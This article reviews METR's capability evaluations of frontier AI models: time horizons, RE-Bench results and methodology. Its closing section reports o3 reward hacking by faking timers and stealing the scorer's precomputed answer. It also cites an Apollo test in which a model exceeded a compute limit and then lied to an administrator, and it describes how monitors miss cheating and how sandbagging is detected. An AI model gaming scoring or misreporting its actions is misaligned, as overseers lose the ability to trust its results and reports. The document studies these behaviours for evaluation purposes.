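These percentages are calculated from METR's two published points; METR did not observe them directly. Rounding shifts them slightly. If the 80% horizon were 25 or 35 minutes instead of 30, the 8-hour figure would be between 27% and 31% and the 20-hour figure between 14% and 18%.

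METR also tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or an early version of it, on two projects outside the suite: a program that tells the user when and where to stargaze, and a text-based adventure game. METR thought each would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts at each project, as GPT-5 had. Ten failures are compatible with a 16% success rate, because an agent with that rate would fail ten independent attempts about 17% of the time. Attempts at the same project tend to succeed or fail together, which makes ten failures even more likely.

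A 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the same agent again would therefore help mainly on the tasks with mixed results.

### From DeepSeek-V3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet

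METR first put DeepSeek-V3's horizon at slightly over 30 minutes. Three weeks later, its report on DeepSeek-R1 gave slightly under 33 minutes for V3 and slightly over 35 for R1. Between the two reports, METR dropped eight tasks and replaced a general pass mark of 0.8 with a separate mark for each task. METR placed R1 slightly above o1-preview and roughly level with the frontier models of September 2024. No model in either comparison had an 80% horizon above 20 minutes.

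METR estimated a horizon of around 30 minutes for GPT-4.5, and OpenAI (2025) published the estimate in the model's system card. METR based it on quick experiments with an earlier checkpoint, using a scaffold designed for o1. The model's performance fell between GPT-4o's and o1's.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did considerably better, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, the longest of the 13 models Kwa and colleagues tested. It could complete about half of the hour-long tasks but was dependable only on tasks about a quarter as long.

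In June 2025 METR reported on six DeepSeek and Qwen models and also published estimates for older models. The table gives a selection, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon, minutes | 80% horizon, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 2 (1–5) | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5 (2–11) | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 (4–18) | 1.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | June 2024 | 18 (9–35) | 3.2 |
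| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 (9–35) | 3.9 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 (11–40) | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 23 (11–42) | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 27 (14–51) | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | 29 (13–58) | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 (13–64) | 3.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 (18–82) | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 54 (28–89) | 15 |

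On a larger set of tasks, METR's estimate of DeepSeek-V3's horizon fell from about 33 minutes to 18, and its estimate for R1 fell from 35 minutes to 27. METR had warned in the R1 report that the result depended on which tasks it used. The rankings changed less than the estimates. V3 still tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old), and R1 was still slightly ahead of o1-preview.

METR concluded that the DeepSeek models of mid-2025 were about as capable as frontier models from late 2024. The newest, R1-0528, had almost the same horizon as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), which Anthropic had released seven months earlier. Qwen2.5-72B only matched the original GPT-4, released 18 months before it. METR spent roughly one working day eliciting each model's capabilities, less than it had for some others, so the Chinese models may have been closer to the frontier than the table suggests.

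### Why GPT-4o went from 30 minutes to nine

METR had found GPT-4o's performance similar to that of people given 30 minutes per task, yet its 50% horizon is about nine minutes. The figures differ because the 30-minute limit matches average scores over the whole task suite, whereas the horizon is a single point on the agent's success curve, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

The two figures differ because the agent gains more from occasional successes on long tasks than it loses by failing short ones. The 2024 tasks mostly took people between about five minutes and eight hours, so an agent with a nine-minute horizon, near the bottom of that range, has few short tasks to fail and many long ones on which it sometimes succeeds. People with a nine-minute limit can't finish any of the long tasks, so they need more time to reach the same average.

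To get a rough idea of the size of this effect, suppose a suite's task lengths are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between five minutes and eight hours, and people finish every task shorter than their time limit and none that is longer. An agent with GPT-4o's 50% and 80% horizons would score about 25%, and people would need a time limit of about 16 minutes to match that score. The mix of task lengths could therefore explain a good part of the gap, but not all of it. METR had also stopped giving partial credit, changed the tasks, and collected more human times.

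o1 shows almost the same ratio. Its agent matched people with two-hour limits, and its horizon is 39 minutes, about a third as long. The fourfold rise from GPT-4o to o1 therefore survives the change of method, since 39 minutes is also about four times nine.

The wording of the early 2025 reports made the change easy to miss. In one report, V3 did significantly better than GPT-4o, but METR described V3's performance as comparable to what people can achieve in slightly over 30 minutes, which sounds the same as GPT-4o's old result.

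### o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

Across these three OpenAI models, METR's time horizon estimates rose from minutes to hours between April and November 2025. The table also includes the estimates from *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), for which METR re-measured the horizons with a larger set of tasks.

| Model | Report | 50% horizon, original suite | 80% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, re-measured January 2026 |
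|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min (46 min – 2 h 49 min) | 20 min | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min – 3 h 21 min) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min (1 h 8 min – 4 h 41 min) | 26 min | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min – 8 h) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min (1 h 15 min – 5 h 50 min) | About 30 min | Not in the January release |

On the original suite, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon is 18% longer than GPT-5's. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The November result is good evidence that the new model was not a large improvement on GPT-5, which is what METR needed to know for its risk judgement. It is much weaker evidence that the model was any better than GPT-5, although METR's qualitative impressions and other benchmark scores also suggested a mild improvement.

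GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon exceeds GPT-4o's by much more than the uncertainty in the estimates. On the original suite, it is about 18 times as long, and the lower end of its interval is four times the upper end of GPT-4o's.

### The 2026 re-measurement

For *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. Most of the tasks it removed or changed had confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or loopholes that made cheating easy. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, a widely used program from the UK AI Security Institute.

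These changes raised the estimates for newer models and lowered them for the oldest. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, o3's by 29% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 7%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributes most of this to the new tasks and to chance, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty than the original ones.

GPT-4o's horizon fell from about nine minutes to five or six. Some of the fall came from the move to new software, Inspect, which lowered GPT-4o's estimate to six minutes even on the original tasks. Both GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, probably because its scaffold suited them better.

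Progress therefore looks faster on the new suite. GPT-5's horizon is about 15 times GPT-4o's on the original tasks and around 40 times on the new ones. Progress is rapid on both, but the size of the increase depends heavily on which tasks METR included.

*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes a mistake in the curve fitting that METR corrected in March 2026. The program had been maximising the fit to the data minus a penalty on steep slopes. The penalty was meant to have little influence, but it made every curve slightly too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak ones, and generally lowered the 80% horizons.

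The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. It came after the January table, so GPT-5's estimate of 3 hours 34 minutes may be somewhat too high. A full 20% reduction would still leave it at about 2 hours 51 minutes, longer than the original estimate. The mistake also affected the original estimates, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's. That model's curve was too shallow, so the 29% and 16% success rates on 8-hour and 20-hour tasks are probably a little too high as well.

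### What the error bars leave out

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap. It repeatedly draws task families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks, and recalculates the horizon each time. The 95% interval contains the middle 95% of the results and shows how much the estimate might have changed with a different sample of similar tasks. For most models in the 2025 reports, it runs from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate.

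The errors are strongly correlated between models. If the sample contains unusually easy two-hour tasks, every model's estimated horizon goes up. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident about the trend across models than about any one model's horizon.

The intervals don't account for errors in the human times, and these errors can be large. METR's 2026 analysis suggests that 80% of individual contractors' times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR estimated the effect of these errors by adding more noise to the times and extrapolating back to zero noise. By this estimate, the errors had no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models released before Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released after the last of the twelve reports, but they made the 80% horizons too short, even for those earlier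 models.

As in 2024, the choice of contractors can also bias the human times. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR relies on a small, biased sample of its staff's peers. METR accepts that top engineers would be faster than its contractors, so using their times would shorten the horizons. But METR also ignores failed attempts, which leaves out many of the people who found a task hard, and counting them would lengthen the horizons. It is unclear which error is larger.

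Familiarity with the work makes an even bigger difference. Kwa and colleagues had contractors make real repairs to METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The agents' results were in line with what the contractors' times predicted, but worse than what the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. If the same ratio held for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's tasks, its horizon would correspond to 9 to 32 minutes of work by someone who already knew the project.

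The horizon also applies only to the kind of work in the suite. When METR used the same method on visual computer tasks, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models had trouble seeing what was on the screen. Within the suite, agents did worse on "messier" tasks, which have more features of real work, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Kwa and colleagues checked each longer task for 16 such features and found that each additional one lowered the average success rate by about eight percentage points. These tasks had an average of 3.2 features, and the researchers thought writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

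The choice of curve introduces another uncertainty. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and a logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability. These failures make the fitted curve shallower, which tends to lengthen the 50% horizon and shorten the 80% horizon. METR tested the effect on Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model from February 2026, by changing every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially, so this problem mainly affects models near the top of the suite.

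The 80% horizon deserves less weight than the 50% horizon. The formula has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately, and better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% figure. METR also tested how well different curves predict results on task families not used to fit them, and a version that gave every model the same slope did best. Much of the apparent difference in slope between models may therefore be noise, in which case GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 80% horizon adds little to what its 50% horizon shows.

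### How long a horizon the suite can measure

A suite can measure a horizon only if it contains enough tasks that the agent fails. The original suite had few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical forum post, counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the horizons of the leading 2025 models. It adds that the task topics are public, so a developer could train for them, even by accident.

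METR later checked part of this concern by excluding the tasks whose full contents are public, about 15% of the enlarged suite. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%. This is evidence against models having memorised the published tasks, but a developer could still read the list of topics and train on similar tasks.

Human completion times are least reliable for the longest tasks. People had completed timed attempts at only six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in the original suite, and five of the 31 in the enlarged one. If METR consistently misjudges the length of long tasks, its horizons for the strongest models and its estimate of how much progress sped up in 2025 will be wrong in the same direction.

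Faulty tasks can also make a model's measured horizon too low, because even a capable agent fails a task that is impossible. Removing the seven faulty tasks that METR identified raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, still well inside the original interval. Those seven are about 4% of the suite, which is tolerable for a 50% horizon but would make a 99% horizon meaningless. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

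In November 2025, METR built a "composite" agent to find out how much longer a time horizon its task suite could still measure. It took the best agent's results on each task and fitted the curve as though they all came from a single agent. The composite had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven faulty tasks. Removing those tasks lengthened the composite's horizon by more than half, compared with 28% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so faulty tasks affect the estimate more as agents approach the limit of what the suite can measure.

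METR treated the composite's 10-hour horizon as a lower bound on the longest horizon that the suite could legitimately measure. The estimate is generous because METR picked the luckiest agent on each task after seeing the results, and some of the successes may have involved cheating. METR did not think anyone could build an agent that came close to that horizon with one attempt per task. Still, it is nearly four times GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon and well above the top of that model's interval, which supports METR's view that the model's own failures, more than the limits of the suite, determined its result.

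METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as "now nearly saturated". In April 2025, a commenter on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* had calculated that, at the recent pace, models would reach a time horizon of 16 hours within another year and HCAST could no longer measure them. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

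## The separate test of AI research ability

RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) supplies only seven of the 170 tasks used to measure the time horizon. METR also scored those seven separately in several reports, because AI research automation is one of the two dangers it tests for. METR's Neev Parikh said in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview for the podcast The Cognitive Revolution recorded in December 2024, that the group would concentrate on this danger and give less attention to autonomous replication.

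### Seven open-ended problems

Most of METR's tasks end when the agent produces a correct answer. A RE-Bench task starts with a solution that works but is poor, and the person or agent has to improve it as much as possible in the time allowed. Parikh described five of the seven in detail:

| Task | Goal |
|---|---|
| Optimise a kernel | Make a low-level program for a graphics processor (GPU) run as fast as possible |
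| Optimise LLM Foundry | Shorten the running time of a script that fine-tunes a language model, without changing the resulting model |
| Scaling law experiment | Predict the best settings for a model, and how well it will perform, by training only models that use up to a fifth of its computing power |
| Restricted architecture | Build a language model without using division or exponentiation |
| Fix embedding | Repair a model in which the internal representations of words are scrambled |

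The other two tasks are about making a model perform better than a reference model, for example by fine-tuning it to answer questions.

No researcher would have to avoid division, but in the talk *METR Updates & Research Directions*, METR's founder Beth Barnes explains that this kind of restriction stops an agent from repeating a standard tutorial from memory. Each task can run on six GPUs or fewer, so the tasks don't test the ability to manage a frontier developer's huge training runs.

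A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and a score of 1 means matching a reference solution, which the task's designer usually spent several days writing. A few people have scored above 1. METR deliberately made the early gains easy so that weak agents would still score something. Later gains are harder, so a score of 0.6 is more than twice as impressive as 0.3.

### The experts and their eight hours

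For comparison, METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 people with professional experience in machine learning. They were contacts of METR's staff, applicants for research jobs at METR, and graduate students. METR gave them tasks in their own areas, and their average score after eight hours was 0.64. Each task had about ten attempts, so a single expert's result can shift a model's percentile on that task by about ten points.

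METR let these experts use language models, which it had forbidden in the timed attempts at its general tasks. RE-Bench therefore compares agents with experts who could use AI assistance, a higher standard than experts working alone.

People and agents get equal amounts of time. Parikh said this was simpler than giving them equal amounts of money, which would have meant accounting separately for labour and computing. The choice probably makes the agents look worse, because an hour of an expert's work cost far more than the tokens an agent used in an hour.

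The experts made little progress in the first two hours, which they spent mostly on understanding the problem and reading about it. The agents could also look things up online, but they didn't. They wrote and tested a solution within minutes, then often got stuck repeating the same approach. Starting again is frequently a better use of an agent's time than continuing.

### The best of many short attempts

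METR takes advantage of this with its "best of k" method, which divides the time budget into *k* separate attempts and counts only the best one. For DeepSeek-R1, METR used 30-minute attempts, so a one-hour result is the best of two attempts, a two-hour result is the best of four, and a 16-hour result is the best of 32.

If a single attempt reaches a given score with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts reaches it is:

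1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the agent reaches a score in 5% of attempts, it has about a 10% chance of reaching that score at least once in two attempts and about an 81% chance in 32. The attempts can run at the same time, so with enough computers, 16 hours of attempts could finish in half an hour.

Choosing the best attempt is easy on RE-Bench, where a program calculates the score. In research without a clear score, someone would have to work out which of the 32 results was best. Choosing the best attempt also rewards luck. METR left the scaling law experiment out of its separate results for the DeepSeek models because agents often did well on it by happening to pick good numbers. Those results therefore cover six tasks.

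METR ran R1 at least seven times on each task. If that figure counts 30-minute attempts, METR did not have 32 separate attempts for the 16-hour result and must have resampled a small number of them. A score that R1 reaches in 5% of attempts would have only a 30% chance of appearing among seven. If it did appear, almost every resampled set of 32 would contain it. Results for long budgets would then depend heavily on whether METR happened to see a rare success.

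METR extended the human results in the same way, simulating 16 hours of work with the better of two different experts' eight-hour attempts, and 32 hours with the best of four. The median 16-hour result therefore equals the 71st percentile of single eight-hour attempts, and the median 32-hour result equals the 84th.

This probably underestimates what people can do with more time. An expert who continued for a second day would build on the first day's work, whereas the second expert in a simulated pair starts from nothing. METR also asked people to get a good score within two hours and the best possible score within eight, which may have lowered their results at both points.

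### From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to DeepSeek-R1

When METR released RE-Bench in late 2024, leading models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 ranked between the 10th and 40th percentiles of the experts over eight hours, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Combining many separate attempts improved the agents' ranking considerably, but the best experts still did better.

DeepSeek-V3 matched an expert at the 24th percentile when both had eight hours, according to METR. It performed at the same level as Claude 3 Opus, a model from March 2024, and substantially below o1 and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. V3 needed 16 hours to do about as well as o1 did in one hour.

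R1 reached the 28th percentile, but with 16 hours per task. The four-point gap doesn't show that R1 was better than V3, because the time budgets differ, and with so few experts per task it would mean little even at equal budgets. METR judged R1 only marginally better than V3 on these tasks too. METR didn't think slowness under the time limit explained why R1 did worse than o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), because R1 divided its time between thinking and running commands much as other models did.

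Differences between the agents are another possible cause. METR did less elicitation for RE-Bench than for its general tasks, partly because it had no separate practice problems. The DeepSeek models ran in a scaffold called AIDE, while the Claude models ran in a version of another scaffold, Flock. For budgets of two hours or more, o1's attempts lasted two hours instead of 30 minutes. R1's agent also used V3 to give feedback on R1's work, because R1 was slow and the feedback was comparatively easy to write.

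METR's reports are also inconsistent about GPT-4o. The R1 report's summary describes R1 as comparable to GPT-4o, but its results section places R1 lower. The V3 report's summary puts V3 very slightly above GPT-4o, but its results section puts it below. The sentence in the two results sections is the same apart from the model's name, so METR may have copied it from the V3 report into the R1 report. The next sentence, which equates 16 hours of R1's work with one hour of o1's, also appears in both reports. It may have been copied too, which makes it weaker evidence about R1. The reports consistently place both DeepSeek models well behind o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new).

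METR concluded from these results that neither DeepSeek model was likely to be able to significantly speed up progress in AI algorithms. Such a conclusion is safer for a model that performs far below the experts than for one close to their level.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR reported on in April 2025, may have been closer to human experts. PulseAugur's *METR finds Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows strong AI R&D capabilities* describes its performance as comparable to theirs on some RE-Bench tasks when the model had enough time, but this is weak evidence because the summary is machine-written.

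### The puzzle of o3

METR published its results for o3 and o4-mini twelve days after the Claude 3.7 Sonnet report. o3 had the longest time horizon of any model METR had reported on, well above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but it did worse than some older models on RE-Bench. Readers wondered whether o3 was a real advance or had improved on only one kind of task.

The horizon comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was reasonably fair. In the discussion under *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a METR employee said METR had retested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same version of the tasks. o3 had a limit of 16 million tokens per attempt and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 2 million, but METR had chosen the lower limit to be high enough not to hold an agent back. The employee mostly didn't expect a higher limit to help much, though he said this view might be out of date.

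One reply to the puzzle was that the RE-Bench result came from only five tasks, while the horizon came from almost 200. If an agent's score on one of the five tasks falls from 1 to 0, its average falls by 0.2, which could easily put it behind a model that is no better at research. A reader in the same discussion agreed that the small sample was a reason for caution and preferred to rely on HCAST.

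Another suggestion was that OpenAI had trained o3 and o4-mini on tasks more like HCAST's than RE-Bench's. The two models had solved some HCAST tasks longer than four hours on which no earlier model had done well, so their progress was not limited to short tasks. But the training explanation was a guess, and it fits poorly with another comment from METR's staff. They grouped HCAST with RE-Bench as well-defined, automatically scored tasks that companies can train on, and contrasted both with more realistic work.

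Cheating also lowered o3's score. OpenAI reported that o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in five of 24 attempts at the kernel task, and those attempts scored zero under METR's rule on cheating. Across all of METR's tasks, o3 tried to cheat in only about 1% of attempts, so the rule would have lowered its score more on RE-Bench than on HCAST. If the five attempts would otherwise have been typical, the zeros reduced o3's average on the kernel task by about a fifth and its average over five similar tasks by about 4%. Taking the best of several attempts would make the reduction smaller, because an honest attempt can replace a dishonest one. Cheating could explain a large deficit only if it was also common on the other tasks.

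METR's later data suggest that o3 was not weak at these problems. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* gives success rates on all seven tasks, taken from the records METR released with its time horizon work. Each attempt either passes or fails, and the rates count every attempt rather than only the best of several. All seven count as eight-hour tasks, so these rates can be compared with the success rate that each model's time horizon curve predicts for that length. The predictions in the table are calculated from the 50% and 80% horizons that METR published in June 2025.

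| Model | 50% horizon, minutes | Predicted success on an eight-hour task | Success on RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18 | 5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18 | 7% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27 | 10% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29 | 11% | 9% |
| o1 | 39 | 14% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 9% | 3% |
| o4-mini | 78 | 18% | 18% |
| o3 | 92 | 18% | 19% |

On this measure, o3 did better than any earlier model in the table, and almost exactly as well as its time horizon predicts. A model with a horizon of an hour and a half should fail most eight-hour tasks, so a low success rate on RE-Bench is compatible with a record horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than its horizon predicts. The agreement for o3 is not fully independent evidence, because METR included the RE-Bench tasks when fitting the curves, but they were a small part of the suite.

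The ranking therefore depends on the scoring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed only 3% of single attempts, yet it may have matched experts on some tasks given enough time. Both can be true if it often made partial progress and METR kept the best of many attempts. Partial scores are more useful for judging whether a model can help a researcher improve something, and pass rates for judging whether it can finish the work by itself.

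In its June 2025 report on the DeepSeek and Qwen models, METR no longer gave a separate RE-Bench result and used the tasks only as part of the time horizon. On the seven RE-Bench tasks, Stanford AIMS Lab lists success rates of 38% for GPT-5 and 35% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which is consistent with METR's finding that the newer model was not a large improvement. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 97% of the time. The pass mark can no longer separate models at that level, though an open-ended score still could.

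## Cheating and hidden ability

A test score measures a model's ability only if the model tries to do the task as intended. Scores can be too high because of reward hacking, where a model exploits the scoring or the environment instead of doing the task, or too low because of sandbagging, where it deliberately performs below its ability. METR found many cases of reward hacking in 2025, but no clear case of a model sandbagging without being told to.

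Cheating changes a model's score and shows that the model may act against the tester's intent. If a model will cheat to raise its score, testers can't assume it would never deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. Sandbagging would be more dangerous, because METR mostly bases its conclusions of low risk on evidence that a model's abilities are limited.

### The assessment of o3 and o4-mini

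METR spent 15 days testing early versions of o3 and o4-mini before OpenAI released the models in April 2025. OpenAI gives their 50% time horizons as about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. Both exceeded those of other public models and METR's projections from earlier trends. METR's long-run estimate is that the horizon doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown from just under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to only a little over an hour by April. But o3's confidence interval started at 46 minutes, so its result alone was weak evidence that progress had sped up.

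METR did not think the results showed that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, but it thought they showed a need for more thorough testing, including tests during development and tests for sandbagging.

o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of its attempts. One case came from the kernel task in RE-Bench. The scoring program times the agent's program, and o3 replaced the timing functions so that they recorded almost no elapsed time. Its program then appeared implausibly fast.

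METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes a more elaborate attempt at a similar task. The scoring program had already calculated the correct answer to compare with o3's. o3 wrote a program that searched the running scorer for this answer and returned it without doing the calculation. The program also disabled the step that let the scorer measure the real running time.

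### How often o3 cheated

The published cheating rates depend heavily on the tasks. OpenAI counted five successful cases of cheating in 24 attempts at the kernel task. METR found cheating in 0.7% of attempts at HCAST tasks and said it was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every attempt.

These figures are hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 1%. If METR ran 1,000 attempts at general tasks and 24 at each of five RE-Bench tasks, the June rates would give about seven cases on the general tasks and 36 on RE-Bench, together nearly 4% of all attempts.

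The counting method probably explains much of the difference. For the June figures, METR first looked for suspiciously high scores on RE-Bench, then read every attempt in the three task families where those scores had revealed cheating. METR found far more cases this way, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not earned high scores. OpenAI's figure of five in 24 includes only successful tampering. The 1% figure is therefore best read as a minimum.

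The higher cheating rate on RE-Bench also makes cheating a better explanation for o3's low average there. If the attempts in which o3 cheated would otherwise have earned typical scores, a 30% cheating rate lowered its average by about 30%, far more than the five kernel attempts alone would have.

METR offers several possible reasons for the gap between the two suites. On RE-Bench, the model could see the entire scoring program, which made the program easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea of doing so. The RE-Bench tasks are also harder, and METR ran them with different scaffolds.

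METR couldn't use high scores to detect cheating on HCAST, where no score can exceed 1, so it had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the transcripts and report suspicious attempts, which people then reviewed. METR compared the two methods on RE-Bench attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new). Both found the same two cases, the automated monitor found two more, and the search for high scores found one more. If the methods missed cases independently, the expected total would be 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, one more than METR found. The true number could be higher, since both methods could miss an attempt in which the model cheated unsuccessfully and described its method vaguely.

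Some cases are hard to classify. In a task with programming-contest problems, agents often assumed the answers were stored somewhere and wrote code to read them, but no answers were stored. METR counted this as reward hacking because agents might have learned the habit in training. It left out the task that forbids certain operations, because an agent that used them might have forgotten the rule.

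### Whether o3 knew that it was cheating

Older programs that exploited their scoring often had no concept of what their designers wanted, but o3 could sometimes recognise, when asked, that its cheating went against the user's intention. After it had planned to steal the precalculated answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, it consistently judged that its cheating did follow the user's intention.

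Reasoning traces are more direct evidence of whether a model was considering the user's wishes when it acted than answers it gives afterwards. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR wrote instructions for an automated classifier, which OpenAI ran on the reasoning behind 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. OpenAI then shared the 15 highest-scoring traces and 10 chosen at random from the rest. METR confirmed that the flagged traces contained reasoning about reward hacking, but 10 random traces are too few to estimate how much the classifier missed.

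METR also tested whether instructions would stop o3 from cheating on RE-Bench's LLM Foundry task, in which the agent has to speed up a fine-tuning script. METR added one of four instructions to the prompt, ran each version 20 times, and checked whether o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. With the fourth instruction, which presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

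METR concluded that the models seemed misaligned with the user's goals. o3 may instead have treated the tasks as games in which unusual solutions were welcome. The explicit instructions make this less likely, though METR acknowledged that even its story about scientists was obviously contrived. A model might act differently if it believed the stakes were real.

Training is a simpler explanation for the models' cheating than a wish to deceive. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, and developers use it in settings that resemble METR's tasks. The human contractors were paid more for better scores, but METR knew of only one case in which a contractor cheated in this way. However, they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

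o3 also described its methods openly, which makes its cheating limited evidence about sandbagging. A model that sandbags has to conceal what it is doing for the strategy to work. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has more direct evidence that o3 could do this. According to OpenAI, Apollo found that o3 and o4-mini sometimes sandbagged or sabotaged tasks when this helped their goals and they could plausibly deny it.

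In one test, Apollo gave a model 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 for a subordinate agent, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original amount. Apollo gives models a goal and strongly pushes them to pursue it, so its tests show what models can do under pressure but not how often they would do it in METR's tests. METR noticed nothing in o3's outputs that suggested sandbagging, but thought the outputs might not reveal it.

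### Rescoring GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to review 385 attempts by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. The monitor flagged 27, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of those as reward hacking. METR counted the 14 as failures, which cut the 50% time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. The top of the confidence interval fell from ten hours to six.

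The 14 attempts were less than 4% of the total but changed the estimate by more than a quarter. Successes on long tasks, where an agent usually fails, affect the top of the curve most, so some of the cheating probably occurred on those tasks.

The monitor had caught 95% of known reward hacks by other models. METR (2025) reported that its best monitor caught 87% on MALT, a labelled collection of transcripts, when set to wrongly flag 5% of innocent attempts. At either rate, METR would have missed only one or two cases beyond the 14. Any missed cheating would make the model look more capable, which is the safer error in an assessment that concludes the risk is low.

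Monitors can also miss blatant cases of cheating. In one MALT transcript, an agent changed the clock so that its program appeared to run 1,000 times faster. A monitor based on o4-mini gave the attempt a suspicion score of zero, with a comment praising its legitimate improvements. GPT-5 was the best monitor METR tested. METR also said that its monitors had missed a few obvious cases when it assessed GPT-5.

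Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had not found a shortcut, but counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. METR also calculated a deliberately generous estimate, which counted successful cheating as success and removed the seven tasks it considered faulty. This raised the horizon to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval of 2 to 17.4 hours. METR said this still seemed far from concerning, so its judgement did not depend on how it scored the 14 attempts.

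### The search for sandbagging

METR looked for sandbagging in 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning. They came from two versions of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and three kinds of test:

| Test | Transcripts | How METR checked them |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench tasks | 31 | Monitor, then people for flagged attempts |
| Subversion Strategy Evals, a separate set of scenarios | 20 | Monitor, then people for flagged attempts |
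| Scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, leak information or let a person die | 30 | People read all of them |

The monitor flagged seven attempts, and people judged all seven to be false alarms. METR ran the three tempting scenarios ten times each, and the model never took the harmful action. METR found no sign of sandbagging in the 81 transcripts.

The strength of this evidence depends on how well the method detects sandbagging. The GPT-5 monitor had caught 79% of the artificial examples in MALT. METR made these by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, refuse them or stall, without getting caught through its code or answers. The model's reasoning often mentioned the instruction, so METR had another model edit the traces, for example by changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task".

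The monitor caught 79% of the artificial sandbagging examples. METR says these examples are often obvious and that a model might be able to hide its intentions better, so the 79% figure is probably too high for realistic sandbagging.

A short calculation gives an idea of what the null result rules out. If a model sandbags in a share *s* of attempts and the method catches a share *c* of those cases, the chance of finding none in *n* independent attempts is:

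(1 − cs)ⁿ

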